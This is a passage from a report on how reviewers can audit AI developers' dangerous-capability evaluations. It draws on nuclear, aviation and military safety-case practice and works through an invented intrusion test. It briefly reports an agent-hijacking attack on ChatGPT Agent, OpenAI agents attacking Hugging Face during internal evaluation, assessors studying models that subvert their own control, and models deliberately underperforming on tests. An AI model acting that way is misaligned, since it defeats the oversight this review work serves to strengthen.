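| Working inside the company | The 4% is consistent with the company's other records, and the reviewer found no stronger result that it left out | AAL-2, if the work extends beyond one model |

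Document review is already an established practice. OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* lists "methodology reviews", which assess how the company evaluates and interprets risk, as one of its three forms of outside testing. Reviewers can find a bad argument this way, but they cannot detect a missing log unless something in the documents refers to it.

Hands-on access helped CAISI find a working attack on ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user. CAISI had early access to the product and later attacked the released version. It found two security flaws but at first thought OpenAI's other protections would stop attackers from using them. After further analysis, it combined the flaws with a technique for hijacking AI agents, and the resulting attack worked about half the time. If CAISI had stopped at its first conclusion, it would have reported the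 flaws as harmless. A reviewer who queries a model for a few days and finds nothing should therefore claim very little.

Rerunning the pipeline could expose a false count or an undisclosed change of model version, but not stronger scaffolds that the developer had tried and left out.

Only someone inside the company is likely to find such omissions. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, makes a broader case for this kind of access in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). The paper argues that tests of the finished model come too late, because some of the worst risks arise while the company is already using the model internally. It also argues that many risks depend on the company's procedures and monitoring, which nobody can examine by querying a model. Apollo has an interest in the outcome because it wants to do this work, but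 it gives a strong example. OpenAI's agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026 during an internal evaluation, so a test of the final version could not have prevented the attack.

Even a reviewer working inside the developer depends on the developer for complete records. No current review can rule out deliberate deception by the developer, because AAL-4 is not yet feasible.

### OpenAI's agreements with four assessors

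In September 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". On 16 November the company announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. The terms show how much access a leading developer will give when no law forces it to.

| Assessor | Subject | Access |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert their own or their successors' alignment or control, and whether anyone would detect it | Code, data, training results and intermediate model versions, for agreed claims, models and periods |
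| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, and the monitoring meant to catch such behaviour | Model versions, transcripts and monitoring records from that run |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own alignment evaluations capture behaviour such as deception | A handful of models, selected evaluations, many transcripts and safety-case documents |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | "Deep access", which the parties have not defined publicly |

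All four agreements concern alignment (whether a model does what its developers intend) and safeguards. None is mainly a check on what a model could do in a cyberattack or in weapons development. A reviewer of dangerous-capability evaluations can use them as examples of terms, but their results will not settle whether a model is below a capability threshold.

UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI may withhold material from Apollo because of technical infeasibility, security risks or intellectual property, but has agreed not to do so merely because the material is unfavourable. Transluce can ask for more access during its work, and OpenAI decides each request. METR can set its own priorities within the selected training run, but Mother Jones found a footnote in which OpenAI acknowledged that the scope was "less expansive" than METR had proposed.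 Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors define their own metrics and criteria rather than simply validate the company's choices. METR's terms come close to this within the agreed scope, but OpenAI had a say in setting that scope.

**Redaction.** According to Apollo's account of its terms with OpenAI, quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Apollo will publish its methods, conclusions and limitations. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind its conclusions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Transluce says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that it keeps editorial control, but that OpenAI can request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information. The announcement doesn't mention a rule against requesting redactions simply because a finding is unfavourable.

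Transluce also cannot publish any results on models that OpenAI uses only internally, even if it found that one of them deceived its users far more often than the released models did. The full report goes to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. No regulator is on the list of recipients, but the European Commission could try to obtain the full report through Article 91 if it needed it to judge OpenAI's compliance. A private confidentiality agreement would not by itself excuse OpenAI from complying with a binding request.

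OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo may talk to, although Apollo can suggest names. The assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with anyone else who approaches them, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*. Apollo may publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. For example, if an engineer mentioned that the team had dropped an evaluation after a bad result, Apollo could not report this on the engineer's word alone.

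**Disclosure of the limits.** The assessors' best protection is their right to describe these restrictions. Apollo can explain how redactions affect its conclusions and disclose that OpenAI declined to confirm something. Transluce will publish what access it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its findings. Readers can then discount conclusions that rest on little evidence, but they still won't know what the missing material contained.

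Goodfire's agreement differs in that its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, although Goodfire also plans to publish findings. Mowshowitz compares it to contract work for OpenAI. The work may well make the models safer, but it gives a regulator less independent evidence than the other three.

### The criticism and OpenAI's reply

Critics mainly object that the agreements fall short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors have very narrow scopes and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. She considers interviews important because employees can point out what an outsider has missed. Transluce itself writes that its access is not comparable to "employee-level" access. Mother Jones, which discloses that its parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, argues that an investigation is not truly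 independent if the company has the final say on much of what the assessors examine.

OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It also said assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list, and that it has a process for getting official statements about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, described the access as deep and focused on the tools and models that matter most for current safety claims.

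OpenAI is right that standards are lacking. The access also goes well beyond an API key: assessors can see intermediate model versions, training data and raw reasoning text. But OpenAI did not explain in its reply why it promised employee-like access in September and gave less in November. It could have opened Slack to assessors or let them talk freely to staff without common standards.

Korbak, Wang and Balesni, who worked with outside assessors at OpenAI, wrote *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* to the company's safety oversight bodies after it fired them. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. The three say that they followed the working norms of the time, and that colleagues no longer know which contacts with outsiders could get them fired. This is their side of a dispute, but if they are right about the effect, even approved employees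 may tell an assessor less, and no access clause would fix that.

The agreements also differ, which makes their results hard to compare. Brundage and colleagues call for disclosure of financial relationships and for standardised terms, so that companies cannot shop for favourable auditors. Transluce already meets some of these demands. It takes no payment from OpenAI, which covers only computing, equipment and workspace, and it will document its working conditions using a published standard from the AI Evaluator Forum. However, OpenAI can reject individual staff members Transluce proposes.

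### How a licence changes the reviewer's position

A nuclear regulator rarely has to negotiate for evidence in this way. Under US law, nobody may operate a commercial power reactor without a licence, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission grants one only if it finds reasonable assurance that the plant will not endanger public health and safety. If the applicant withholds a calculation the regulator needs, the plant does not start. Each week of delay costs the applicant money, so it has a strong reason to provide the calculation.

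Developers of AI models in the EU must notify the Commission when they know that they are developing one of the most advanced models, but they do not need its approval before release. Suppose the Commission asks for the transcripts of the 1,000 intrusion attempts and the developer takes eight weeks to produce them. A licensing regime would delay the release by those eight weeks, whereas the AI Act would let the public use the model in the meantime, unless the Commission had grounds to restrict it. Fines give the developer a reason to answer, but the Commission has to establish a breach before it can impose one.

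A licence would not solve every problem of access. If it applied only at release, it would miss the risks from internal use that Apollo describes. Any shortage of expert staff at the regulator would also delay developers, and the regulator might then feel pressure to approve weak evidence. Staffing is already a concern without licensing. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* reports that the think tank Pour Demain found that the AI Office's planned staff and budget look inadequate.

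A reviewer without the power to license models can still hold a developer to the burden of proof that comes with a safety case. A developer that refuses to show its failed runs has not demonstrated that its model is below the threshold, and the reviewer can say so publicly. The developer, or a regulator with a power like the one in Article 93, then decides whether to stop the release.

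## Checking that the submission can be followed

Full access is of little use if the reviewer cannot follow the evidence. In 1975 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published the Reactor Safety Study, usually called WASH-1400. It estimated how likely accidents at American nuclear power stations were and how much harm they would do. The NRC then asked seven experts to review it. Their report, *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues, 1978), called the study "inscrutable" and found that this made it very difficult to peer review.

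### Why reviewers could not follow WASH-1400

The study consisted of a main report of about 150 pages, a summary and eleven appendices. Together they were nearly a foot thick, with no index or continuous page numbers. Lewis and colleagues describe looking up a subject and being sent from the main report to one appendix after another without reaching a final answer. One appendix repeated word for word some thirty pages of the main report's discussion of common cause failures, in which one event such as a fire disables several safety systems at once. Another appendix referred readers to both places without saying the text was identical, so a reader could have mistaken one argument for two.

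Lewis and colleagues held that a serious colleague should be able to understand the technical basis of a result, or reproduce the calculation, without undue hardship. They added that an analysis that fails this standard is not necessarily wrong, but nobody has a reason to trust it. As far as they knew, every reviewer had struggled to find information in WASH-1400 and to trace its reasoning. Reviewers also had little time between the draft and the final version, and many of the people competent to review the study worked in the reactor industry and may have been reluctant to criticise it.

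After a year's work, the group could judge the method but not the main result. WASH-1400 used event trees, which set out how an accident could develop, and fault trees, which work back from a failure to its possible causes. The group found this approach sound, although one member doubted it could ever show with high confidence that a core melt was very unlikely. The group was certain that the study's error bands were too narrow, but could not say by how much.

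The group also could not say whether the estimated probability of a core melt was too high or too low, because it had no way to weigh two of the study's errors against each other. The study had given operators too little credit for improvising during an accident, which made the risk look larger. It had also treated common cause failures inadequately, which may have made the risk look smaller. Better writing would have made these problems easier to find but would not have supplied the missing data.

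A later comparison for EPRI, the US electricity industry's research institute, concluded that the study's average risk estimate was most likely 12 times too high, and at worst less than four times too low. It also found that the error bars were too narrow by a factor of 13. The industry had an interest in a low estimate of risk, so its agreement that the error bars were too narrow is more persuasive than its view that the average was too high.

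The summary of WASH-1400, which the public and policymakers read far more than any other part, compared deaths from reactor accidents favourably with deaths from causes such as car crashes and hurricanes. The comparison covered only early deaths, not later ones from cancer. Reviewers repeatedly asked the study's staff to label the figures "early fatalities", but the staff did not. A reviewer of an AI evaluation should check the summary against the detailed results. If the summary states that a model "cannot carry out network intrusions" but the results table shows 40 successes, the developer has to correct the summary before the review goes further.

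### What the NRC checks before a detailed review

The NRC now checks whether it can follow a submission before it commits experts to a detailed review. The procedure is in Standard Review Plan 15.0.2, its 2005 staff guide to reviewing accident calculations. According to the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards' *Draft Regulatory Guide DG-1120 and Standard Review Plan Section 15.0.2* (2002), NRC staff wrote the guide in response to concerns from an assessment of the Maine Yankee power station and the review of a new reactor design, the AP600. Although the guide did not come directly from the criticism of WASH-1400, its standard is close to the one Lewis and colleagues used. The NRC requires documents that are "scrutable, complete, unambiguous, accurate, and reasonably self-contained", so that a qualified engineer can understand them without asking their author.

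The first stage is an acceptance review. Staff check that the submission covers every required subject in enough detail for them to start work without immediately asking for more information. If it does not, they send the applicant a letter listing what is missing, and the applicant can revise the submission. A submission can pass this stage even if its calculation is wrong.

The guide lists seven components:

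1. An overview with a "roadmap" of every part of the evaluation model, how the parts relate and where the documents describe them.
2. A description of the accident, from the plant's starting condition through each later event.
3. An account of the tests of the computer code, including why the applicant chose each test and what counted as success.
4. An estimate of the code's uncertainty in a sample calculation.
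5. A theory manual, with the equations, simplifications and limits of each model.
6. A user manual, with instructions for choosing inputs and settings.
7. A quality assurance plan, with controls on changes and a procedure for correcting errors.

The applicant may use other titles or another order, as long as the material is clearly organised. The guide also favours keeping the applicant's answers to the NRC's questions, sorted by subject, with the documents so that a later reader can follow the history of each issue.

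When an applicant uses several computer codes, the user manual must include procedures for passing complete and accurate information from one to the next. AI evaluations need the same procedures. In the invented intrusion test, the scaffold writes a log of each run, the scorer reads the log, and a statistics program counts the scorer's results. If the scaffold cuts off every log at 50,000 words and the model finds the flag after that point, the scorer records a failure, even though both programs are working as designed. A developer can catch this by checking that each log ends with the run's final action, and can catch missing runs by checking that the number of runs stays the same at every step.

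NRC reviewers also confirm either that a code stops with an error message when a required input is missing or outside the acceptable range, or that an independent person checks the inputs. A developer could similarly prevent its pipeline from starting if the model's identifier does not match the version under review.

All tests of a reactor code must use the frozen version that the applicant submitted. The applicant must separately justify each result from another version, because even "small" changes can affect results unexpectedly. For an AI evaluation, the frozen version has to include the model, its system prompt (the standing instructions it receives), the scaffold, the practice network, the scorer and the statistics program. This is harder than freezing a reactor code, because a developer may keep training the model while its safety staff test it. A developer that tested a snapshot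 in March and released a later one in May would have to explain why the March result still applies.

Applicants need time to meet these requirements. Industry representatives complained about the burden when the NRC consulted on its draft guidance, and the NRC responded by allowing shorter submissions for small changes to approved methods.

### Traceable documents can still be hard to understand

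Specialists in nuclear waste disposal distinguish between transparency and traceability, which Lewis and colleagues had treated together. *Transparency and Traceability in Performance Assessment of High-Level Nuclear Waste Repositories* (Mohanty, Sagar and colleagues, 2001) takes its definitions of both from the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency. A report is transparent if its readers can get a clear picture, to their own satisfaction, of what the analysts did, what results they got and why. It is traceable if it contains an unambiguous and complete record of the decisions, assumptions, models and data behind the results.

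At a minimum, the record must show who made each decision or assumption and when, the basis for the assumptions, how the analysts implemented them, and which versions of the codes and data they used. The agency considers an analysis traceable if an independent group could reproduce all or selected parts of it. For an AI evaluation, a practical version of this test is to recompute the result from the run records.

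Transparency depends on the reader, so a report clear to a specialist may be opaque to a minister. Mohanty and colleagues also warn that exhaustive traceability can obscure the main arguments. Mohanty and Sagar (2001), in *Importance of Transparency and Traceability in Building a Safety Case*, suggest one way to limit the detail. A physical constant needs only a reference to a handbook, but a value derived from site measurements needs a full trail back to the raw data. An AI developer could likewise identify an unmodified public tool by its version number and give a detailed history only for the scaffold and scorer it wrote itself.

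The assessment of Yucca Mountain, a proposed underground store for nuclear waste in Nevada, was traceable but not transparent. The US Department of Energy had to estimate the store's performance over 10,000 years. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency and International Atomic Energy Agency's *An International Peer Review of the Yucca Mountain Project TSPA-SR* presents the findings of ten international specialists who reviewed the assessment in 2001. Where they examined supporting documents, they could trace the results well. But the documents were so long and complex that they were "rather impenetrable to all but specialists". The reviewers recommended adding a document of a few tens of pages to explain the whole case to a general audience.

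They also wanted more intermediate results, because the assessment combined probabilities and consequences into averages that were hard to interpret. The invented 4% has the same problem. If the 1,000 runs were 100 attempts at each of ten tasks, the model may have succeeded about four times at each task, or 40 times at one and never at the other nine. In the second case, it can carry out one kind of intrusion 40% of the time, which the overall rate doesn't show. A submission should therefore include the results for each task.

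### The Nimrod safety case

Long documents can also create false confidence. A Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft had a safety case, but on 2 September 2006 it caught fire over Afghanistan after fuel leaked onto a hot pipe, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave led the inquiry and published his findings as the Nimrod Review in 2009. He repeated them for a nuclear industry audience in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017).

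The safety case for the Nimrod aircraft took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to a review quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*. The manufacturers wrote it without involving the people who flew and maintained the aircraft, few of whom knew the safety case existed. When officials signed it off, the manufacturers had not properly dealt with 40% of the risks, including the one that destroyed the aircraft. The safety case did not address the lack of a fire suppression system in the compartment where fuel and hot pipes were close together. Those involved had assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for 30 years.

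Haddon-Cave found similar faults in other military safety cases. They gave trivial hazards as much space as catastrophic ones, and they were written to show that equipment was safe rather than to find out how it might not be. Auditors examined how the safety cases were written but not their substance. He cites a railway inspector's evidence to an earlier inquiry that auditors "tended to chase paper trails" and seldom asked whether the safety case was adequate. An acceptance checklist can fail in the same way if the reviewer counts documents without reading the argument.

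In the same speech, Haddon-Cave nevertheless called safety cases invaluable for analysing and reducing risk. He recommended that the Ministry of Defence keep them but make them shorter, write them in-house and give operators a major role. He also proposed renaming them "risk cases", to make clear that they are about managing risk and do not assume safety. John McDermid and Tim Kelly, safety engineers at the University of York, had similar concerns and held that a safety case should argue that the risks are controlled and show where more work is needed.

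The advice to write safety cases in-house is less helpful for AI, since leading developers already write much of their own safety documentation. They know the system well but also want to release it. Kelly also gives a more relevant warning that writing a safety case and challenging one require different skills, and that the skills to challenge one are too often missing. A reviewer can ask the developer to name the people who tried to find fault with the evaluation and to include their strongest objections.

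### An acceptance checklist for AI evaluations

The nuclear and military examples cover most of what an AI submission needs, but an AI evaluation also depends on assumptions that may appear nowhere in its records. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, argue that developers should have to list these assumptions and justify them to outside experts. For an existing model they identify three:

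- The developer has considered every relevant way in which the model could cause harm.
- A model that fails the test task would also fail at the real, harmful task.
- The testers have drawn out the model's full ability.

The second assumption could easily be false in the intrusion test. If the practice network has no simulated employees, the test cannot show whether the model could get a password by deceiving an employee, so a model could fail every task and still be able to enter a real company's network.

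Barnett and Thiergart think that developers may be able to justify these assumptions when the concern is misuse by people. They see no clear way to do so for a model that acts by itself, because it might find a route to harm that no human has considered, or deliberately underperform in the test. They propose that regulation could stop development when the justifications are inadequate. Applied strictly, that rule could halt much current work, since Barnett and Thiergart say that developers cannot yet justify many of the assumptions. A reviewer can use the list without adopting the rule. At the acceptance stage, the reviewer need only check that the developer has stated and defended each assumption, and the detailed review can judge the defence.

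The checklist below combines these requirements. If any answer is no, the reviewer returns the submission with a list of what is missing.

| Question | What the reviewer should find in the invented example | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Can a non-specialist follow the main argument? | A few pages that lead from 4% to "below the threshold", with the strongest evidence against | Yucca Mountain review, Nimrod Review |
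| Does a roadmap cover every part? | The location of the records for all seven links | NRC |
| Does the submission define the attack? | The attacker's tools, the target and the number of attempts | NRC |
| Do all results come from the frozen version? | An identifier for each component, and a reason for every result from another version | NRC |
| Does information pass intact between components? | Matching run counts in the scaffold, scorer and statistics records | NRC |
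| Did the developer test the pipeline itself? | The scorer's results on runs whose outcome was already known | NRC |
| Can a reader trace each number and decision? | A list of every run, and a record of who chose the scoring rule, when and why | Nuclear waste assessment |
| Has the developer justified its assumptions? | Reasons why failure in the practice network means failure in a real one | Barnett and Thiergart |
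| Does the submission list unresolved problems? | Known faults, unanswered objections and their possible effect on the 4% | Nimrod Review |

Existing AI reporting schemes meet only part of this list. Under the EU's code of practice, a developer gives the AI Office a Model Report that describes how it ran and scored its evaluations and how it elicited the model's performance, which covers much of what a reviewer needs to know about method. For records, the code asks for at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and the AI Office can request more. Five samples show what a run looks like but are too few to check the 4% success rate. If each sample is one run, there is an 82% chance that none of the five is a success. The reviewer would need about 74 random runs for a 95% chance of seeing even one. Requesting all 40 successes and a random selection of failures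 is more efficient.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a second scheme, a standard for public reports that developers can use as a checklist when they present evaluations. It draws on consultation with 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. Its first version covers benchmarks of chemical and biological knowledge and skills, so it does not apply directly to an agent that attacks a simulated network. A reviewer of a biological evaluation could use it alongside the checklist above.

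*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) supports such standards because fuller public reports would let more experts suggest improvements. But some details are dangerous to publish. *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*, from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, would make a study's main findings, public benchmark results and limitations public. It would restrict detailed methods to trusted networks and keep specific model vulnerabilities and private datasets confidential. A public report that followed these tiers would leave out details needed to trace a result fully, so a regulator should ask for a separate confidential version and apply the checklist to that.

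### Tracing the 4%

The reviewer can test the documents by following one important number through them. Mohanty and Sagar recommend tracing forward from the basic information to the computer code and backward from the code to its origins. The same method works for a test result.

The reviewer works backward from the 4% in the summary. The roadmap points to a results table with 40 successes in 1,000 runs, and the table points to a file with one line for each run. The reviewer counts the successes in that file and opens the matching logs to confirm that each contains the flag.

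The file also records the scorer's version. Suppose the developer corrected the scorer partway through, after finding that it rejected some valid flags. The old version scored the first 600 runs and recorded 18 successes, or 3%. The new version scored the other 400 and recorded 22, or 5.5%. The 4% therefore combines results from two versions of the scorer. If the new version found successes at the same rate in the first 600 runs, the total would rise to 55, or 5.5%. Chance could explain some of the gap, but the developer can find out by applying the new version to the old logs, without running the model again.

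Working forward, the reviewer starts with the list of every run the developer began. In this example it contains 1,050 runs, of which the developer excluded 50. A reviewer who only traced the 4% backward would miss those 50, because they are not in the results file. The reviewer needs the reason for each exclusion and the date it was decided. Excluding a run because the practice network failed to start is reasonable if the developer set that rule before seeing any results. If the developer excluded runs after reading the logs, the choice may have depended on the outcome.

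The exclusions could change the conclusion. If all 50 excluded runs were successes, the rate would be 90 out of 1,050, or 8.6%, which is above the 8% threshold. That is unlikely, but without the exclusion records the reviewer cannot rule it out.

### What a reviewer can find from documents alone

A careful reader can find serious errors without running anything, if the authors have written down their method. Lewis and colleagues found one in WASH-1400's analysis of the 1975 fire at the Browns Ferry power station in Alabama. The reactor had eleven relief valves that kept its pressure low. Seven failed early in the fire, and the other four failed after five and a half hours. WASH-1400 estimated how likely those four were to have failed sooner, when the danger would have been greater. It treated the failure as a random event with an average waiting time of five and a half hours, and calculated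 a probability of 63%.

But the failure was not random. The valves ran on compressed air from a shared supply, which ran out because operators had used the valves so often. Lewis and colleagues compared the calculation to saying that a car that travelled 250 miles on one full tank has about a one-in-seven chance of travelling 500 miles on the next tank. They could identify the mistake because they could see the formula and knew how the valves worked.

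A reviewer of an AI evaluation can look for the same kind of mistake. Suppose the run records show that in 900 of the 960 failures, a faulty setting prevented the model from using its main network tool. Those runs provide almost no information about the model's ability. In the 100 runs where the tool worked, the model succeeded 40 times. To find the fault, the reviewer needs only the records and enough technical knowledge to recognise the error message.

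Documents can also show that a developer's own checks are weak. At Yucca Mountain, the analysts had listed the many features, events and processes that might affect the store, then removed those they considered unimportant. The international reviewers checked only a few parts of this work, but they found two potentially important items that it had missed and concluded that the procedure itself had shortcomings. Besides reading the documents, they sent the Department of Energy three sets of written questions and discussed the written answers with its staff. Reviewers of AI evaluations should also expect to need several rounds of questions, even when the submission has passed the acceptance check.

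A reviewer with only the developer's documents cannot tell whether the list of 1,050 runs is complete. To check, the reviewer would have to compare the list with records that the evaluation team did not write, such as the company's logs of computer use.

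## Finding and auditing the links that decide the result

The invented intrusion test produced about ten million words of transcripts, and no reviewer can check all of them with equal care. Reactor and aircraft regulators face the same problem and put most of their effort where an error could change the decision. NRC's *Regulatory Perspectives on Model Validation in High-Level Radioactive Waste Management Programs* (1999), a discussion paper by US and Swedish regulators, says that the more a safety case relies on a model, the more evidence the developer should supply that the model is sound. The regulators "selectively probe" the developer's work for weaknesses.

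In the invented example, the conclusion is that the model is below the 8% threshold. An error matters if it could double the reported 4%, alone or together with other errors.

### Ranking tables

Reactor analysts use a phenomena identification and ranking table, or PIRT, to decide what to examine. NRC's *Phenomena Identification and Ranking Table Process* describes it as a systematic way to gather information from experts and rank that information by its importance to a decision.

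*Development of a PIRT (Phenomena Identification and Ranking Table)*, by Hanson, Wilson and colleagues, describes how they built one for a reactor at the US government's Savannah River Site. They began by specifying the plant and the accident, a complete break of a coolant pipe, because a process that matters in one accident may be irrelevant in another. They then split the accident into two phases. In roughly the first two seconds, the flow of water past the fuel could become unstable. After that, the outcome depended on the emergency cooling system.

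The analysts needed a criterion for judging importance in each phase. For the first phase, they considered four and chose the point at which significant steam pockets form in the water. This criterion was possibly stricter than necessary, but experiments could show how uncertain the predictions were. Finally, they listed every plausible phenomenon in each component and ranked it from 1 to 9 by its influence on the criterion. Some ranks depended on the phase. Pump performance, for example, scored 5 in the first and 7 in the second.

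Three panels produced separate tables, which differed. One panel then compared them and settled most disagreements on technical grounds. Where it could not, it kept the disputed phenomenon and gave it the highest rank anyone had proposed. About 27% of the plausible phenomena received a rank of 5 or more, and later work could concentrate on those. Hanson and colleagues justify this focus by arguing that examining every part of a computer code in the same depth is not worth the cost.

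More work on an important phenomenon adds little if it is already well understood. In *A Phenomena Identification and Ranking Table (PIRT) Exercise for Nuclear Power Plant*, Nowlen, Olivier and colleagues (2008) therefore had seven fire specialists rank both the importance of each phenomenon and the state of knowledge about it. Phenomena that were highly important but poorly understood had priority. The specialists could also rank importance as "uncertain", which meant that somebody should test it and then revise the table.

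These tables depend on the experts' judgement. The fire specialists were sharply divided over whether existing models of smoke detectors were adequate. They also gave sprinklers a low rank for one oil fire because they expected the sprinklers to fail. If they were wrong, the table directed attention away from something that mattered. An AI developer could make the same mistake by assuming that its model is poor at intrusion and concluding that the scorer has few successes to miss and doesn't need checking.

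*Quantitative Phenomena Identification and Ranking Table (QPIRT) for Reactor Safety Analysis* (Yurko and Buongiorno, 2011) argues that an analysis of a simulation code's uncertainty should use the processes that dominate in the code's own calculations. The equivalent for an AI evaluation is to change one link, or recalculate its effect, and see how much the result changes.

The table below ranks the seven links both ways. The errors are invented, and a real table would need the judgement of people who know the evaluation.

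| Link | Possible error | Result after correcting it | State of knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model version | Training continued after the test | Unknown | Poor, unless the developer repeated some runs |
| Elicitation | The testers tried few prompts | Unknown | Poor |
| Scaffold | A better one multiplies successes by 1.5 | 6.0% | Poor |
| Simulated environment | 100 broken runs count as failures | 4.4% | Good, once somebody has read the error messages |
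| Scorer | It misses 20% of successes | 5.0% | Poor, until somebody grades runs by hand |
| Statistics | Chance produced a low result | Up to about 5.4% | Good, if the runs are independent |
| Comparison with the threshold | The policy allows the attacker 20 attempts, but the test measured one | 56% | Good, if the policy is clear |

The reviewer should check the comparison with the threshold first, because it has the largest effect on the result and can be checked by reading the policy. The reviewer should then spend most of the remaining effort on elicitation and the scaffold, since both could have a large effect and nobody knows how large. The environment and scorer have smaller effects, but these can combine.

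### Three errors that together cross the threshold

Suppose the developer checks the scorer, the environment and the scaffold separately. If the scorer misses 20% of successes, the 40 recorded successes are 80% of a true total of 50. If 100 runs were broken, the model had only 900 chances to succeed. If a better scaffold multiplies successes by 1.5, the 40 become 60. No single correction brings the rate to 8%, so the developer reports that its conclusion holds under every check.

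| Errors corrected | Successes / valid runs | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40 / 1,000 | 4.0% |
| Broken runs | 40 / 900 | 4.4% |
| Scorer | 50 / 1,000 | 5.0% |
| Scaffold | 60 / 1,000 | 6.0% |
| Scorer and broken runs | 50 / 900 | 5.6% |
| Scaffold and broken runs | 60 / 900 | 6.7% |
| Scaffold and scorer | 75 / 1,000 | 7.5% |
| All three | 75 / 900 | 8.3% |

Only the last row is above the threshold, so even testing the errors in pairs would miss the problem. Much smaller errors can cause the same problem if there are more of them. Seven errors that each lower the result by a factor of 1.11 would turn a true 8.3% into a reported 4%.

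The calculation multiplies the effects, which assumes that each error has the same proportional effect whether or not the others are present. This may be false. If the better scaffold gained part of its advantage by repairing the broken runs, correcting for both would count the same improvement twice. If it repaired all of them, the combined rate would be 7.5%. The effects can also reinforce each other. Suppose the better scaffold writes its answers in an unusual format, so that the scorer misses 30% of its successes instead of 20%. The 60 recorded successes would then represent about 86 actual successes, and the combined rate would be 9.5%. The reviewer can find out how the effects combine only by having someone make all three corrections in the same set of runs.

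Even if the three corrections are exact, chance still leaves the result uncertain. Multiplying the original interval of 3.0% to 5.4% by the combined factor of 2.08 gives a range of about 6% to 11%.

A combined rate of 8.3% does not show that the model is above the threshold, because the three errors may not all be present. If each had a 20% chance and they were independent, all three would occur together less than 1% of the time. But they may not be independent, since a hurried team may well make several mistakes at once. The calculation is useful because it shows which check would settle the question. If hand grading shows that the scorer misses nothing, the other two errors bring the rate to only 6.7%.

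A cautious assumption in one link doesn't make the whole evaluation cautious, because other links may err in the opposite direction. For this reason, the NRC doesn't accept that one cautious assumption makes a reactor calculation cautious overall. Similarly, a developer that counts partial intrusions as successes scores cautiously, but its result can still be too low if the scaffold is poor.

### How aviation decides which tools need proof

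Aircraft manufacturers use software tools to write and check the software that flies the aircraft. The standard DO-330 sets out how to prove that such a tool is reliable, a process called tool qualification. EASA's *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178* (2017) accepts DO-330 as one way to satisfy European aviation rules, though manufacturers may propose another. The FAA's *AC 20-115D* (2017) is the close American counterpart.

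The amount of proof required depends on what harm the tool could do and how serious a failure of the aircraft software would be. The table gives the required tool qualification level, from 1 (most proof) to 5 (least). A failure of level A software could contribute to a catastrophe, while a failure of level D software would have minor effects.

| What a faulty tool could do | Level A | Level B | Level C | Level D |
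|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insert an error into the aircraft software | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Fail to detect an error, when the manufacturer relies on the tool to drop or reduce another process | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Fail to detect an error, with the other processes still in place | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The middle row exists because aviation relies on several successive checks. Pothon (2013), in *DO-330/ED-215*, explains that when a manufacturer uses a tool to justify dropping another check, the tool has to be more dependable because one fewer check remains. At level 4, the manufacturer must describe everything the tool does and verify that the tool meets its requirements. A manufacturer that cannot supply this evidence may still use the tool at level 5, but has to keep the other check.

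A tool needs no qualification if somebody verifies its output. Pothon (2015), in *Dissimilar tools*, also points out that many tool errors are harmless. A tool that crashes normally produces no output, so the error is noticed. The dangerous errors get into the output and pass every later check. For an AI evaluation, a scorer that crashes on an unfamiliar answer is therefore safer than one that records the answer as a failure and continues.

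Aviation's categories fit four of the seven links. The scaffold, simulated environment, scorer and statistics program can each insert an error into the reported 4%, so when the threshold concerns catastrophic harm, they need strong proof that they work correctly. The scorer belongs in this group, even though it may look like a checking tool, because its verdicts go directly into the reported number. A separate program that searches transcripts for cheating can miss an error but cannot insert one, and the proof it needs depends on whether people still read the transcripts.

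DO-330 helps less with the other three links. The model is the object under test, and elicitation and the comparison with the threshold depend mainly on human judgement. Pothon notes that fields outside aviation have to define their own criteria before they can use the standard. An AI regulator would need to add rules for the judgements made in elicitation and in the comparison with the threshold.

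The exemption for verified output can save a reviewer a lot of work. If somebody reads and confirms all 40 recorded successes, the scorer's positive verdicts need no further proof, and the reviewer can concentrate on the 960 recorded failures, where any missed successes would be.

### Testing the parts and the whole

The NRC requires two types of test for reactor codes. A separate-effects test isolates one physical process, such as heat passing from a fuel rod to water, and shows how accurately the code predicts it. An integral test covers many processes at once, usually in a scaled-down plant, and shows whether the code predicts their interactions. An applicant needs both, because a code can model each process accurately but get their interactions wrong, or predict the overall result correctly while modeling individual processes badly.

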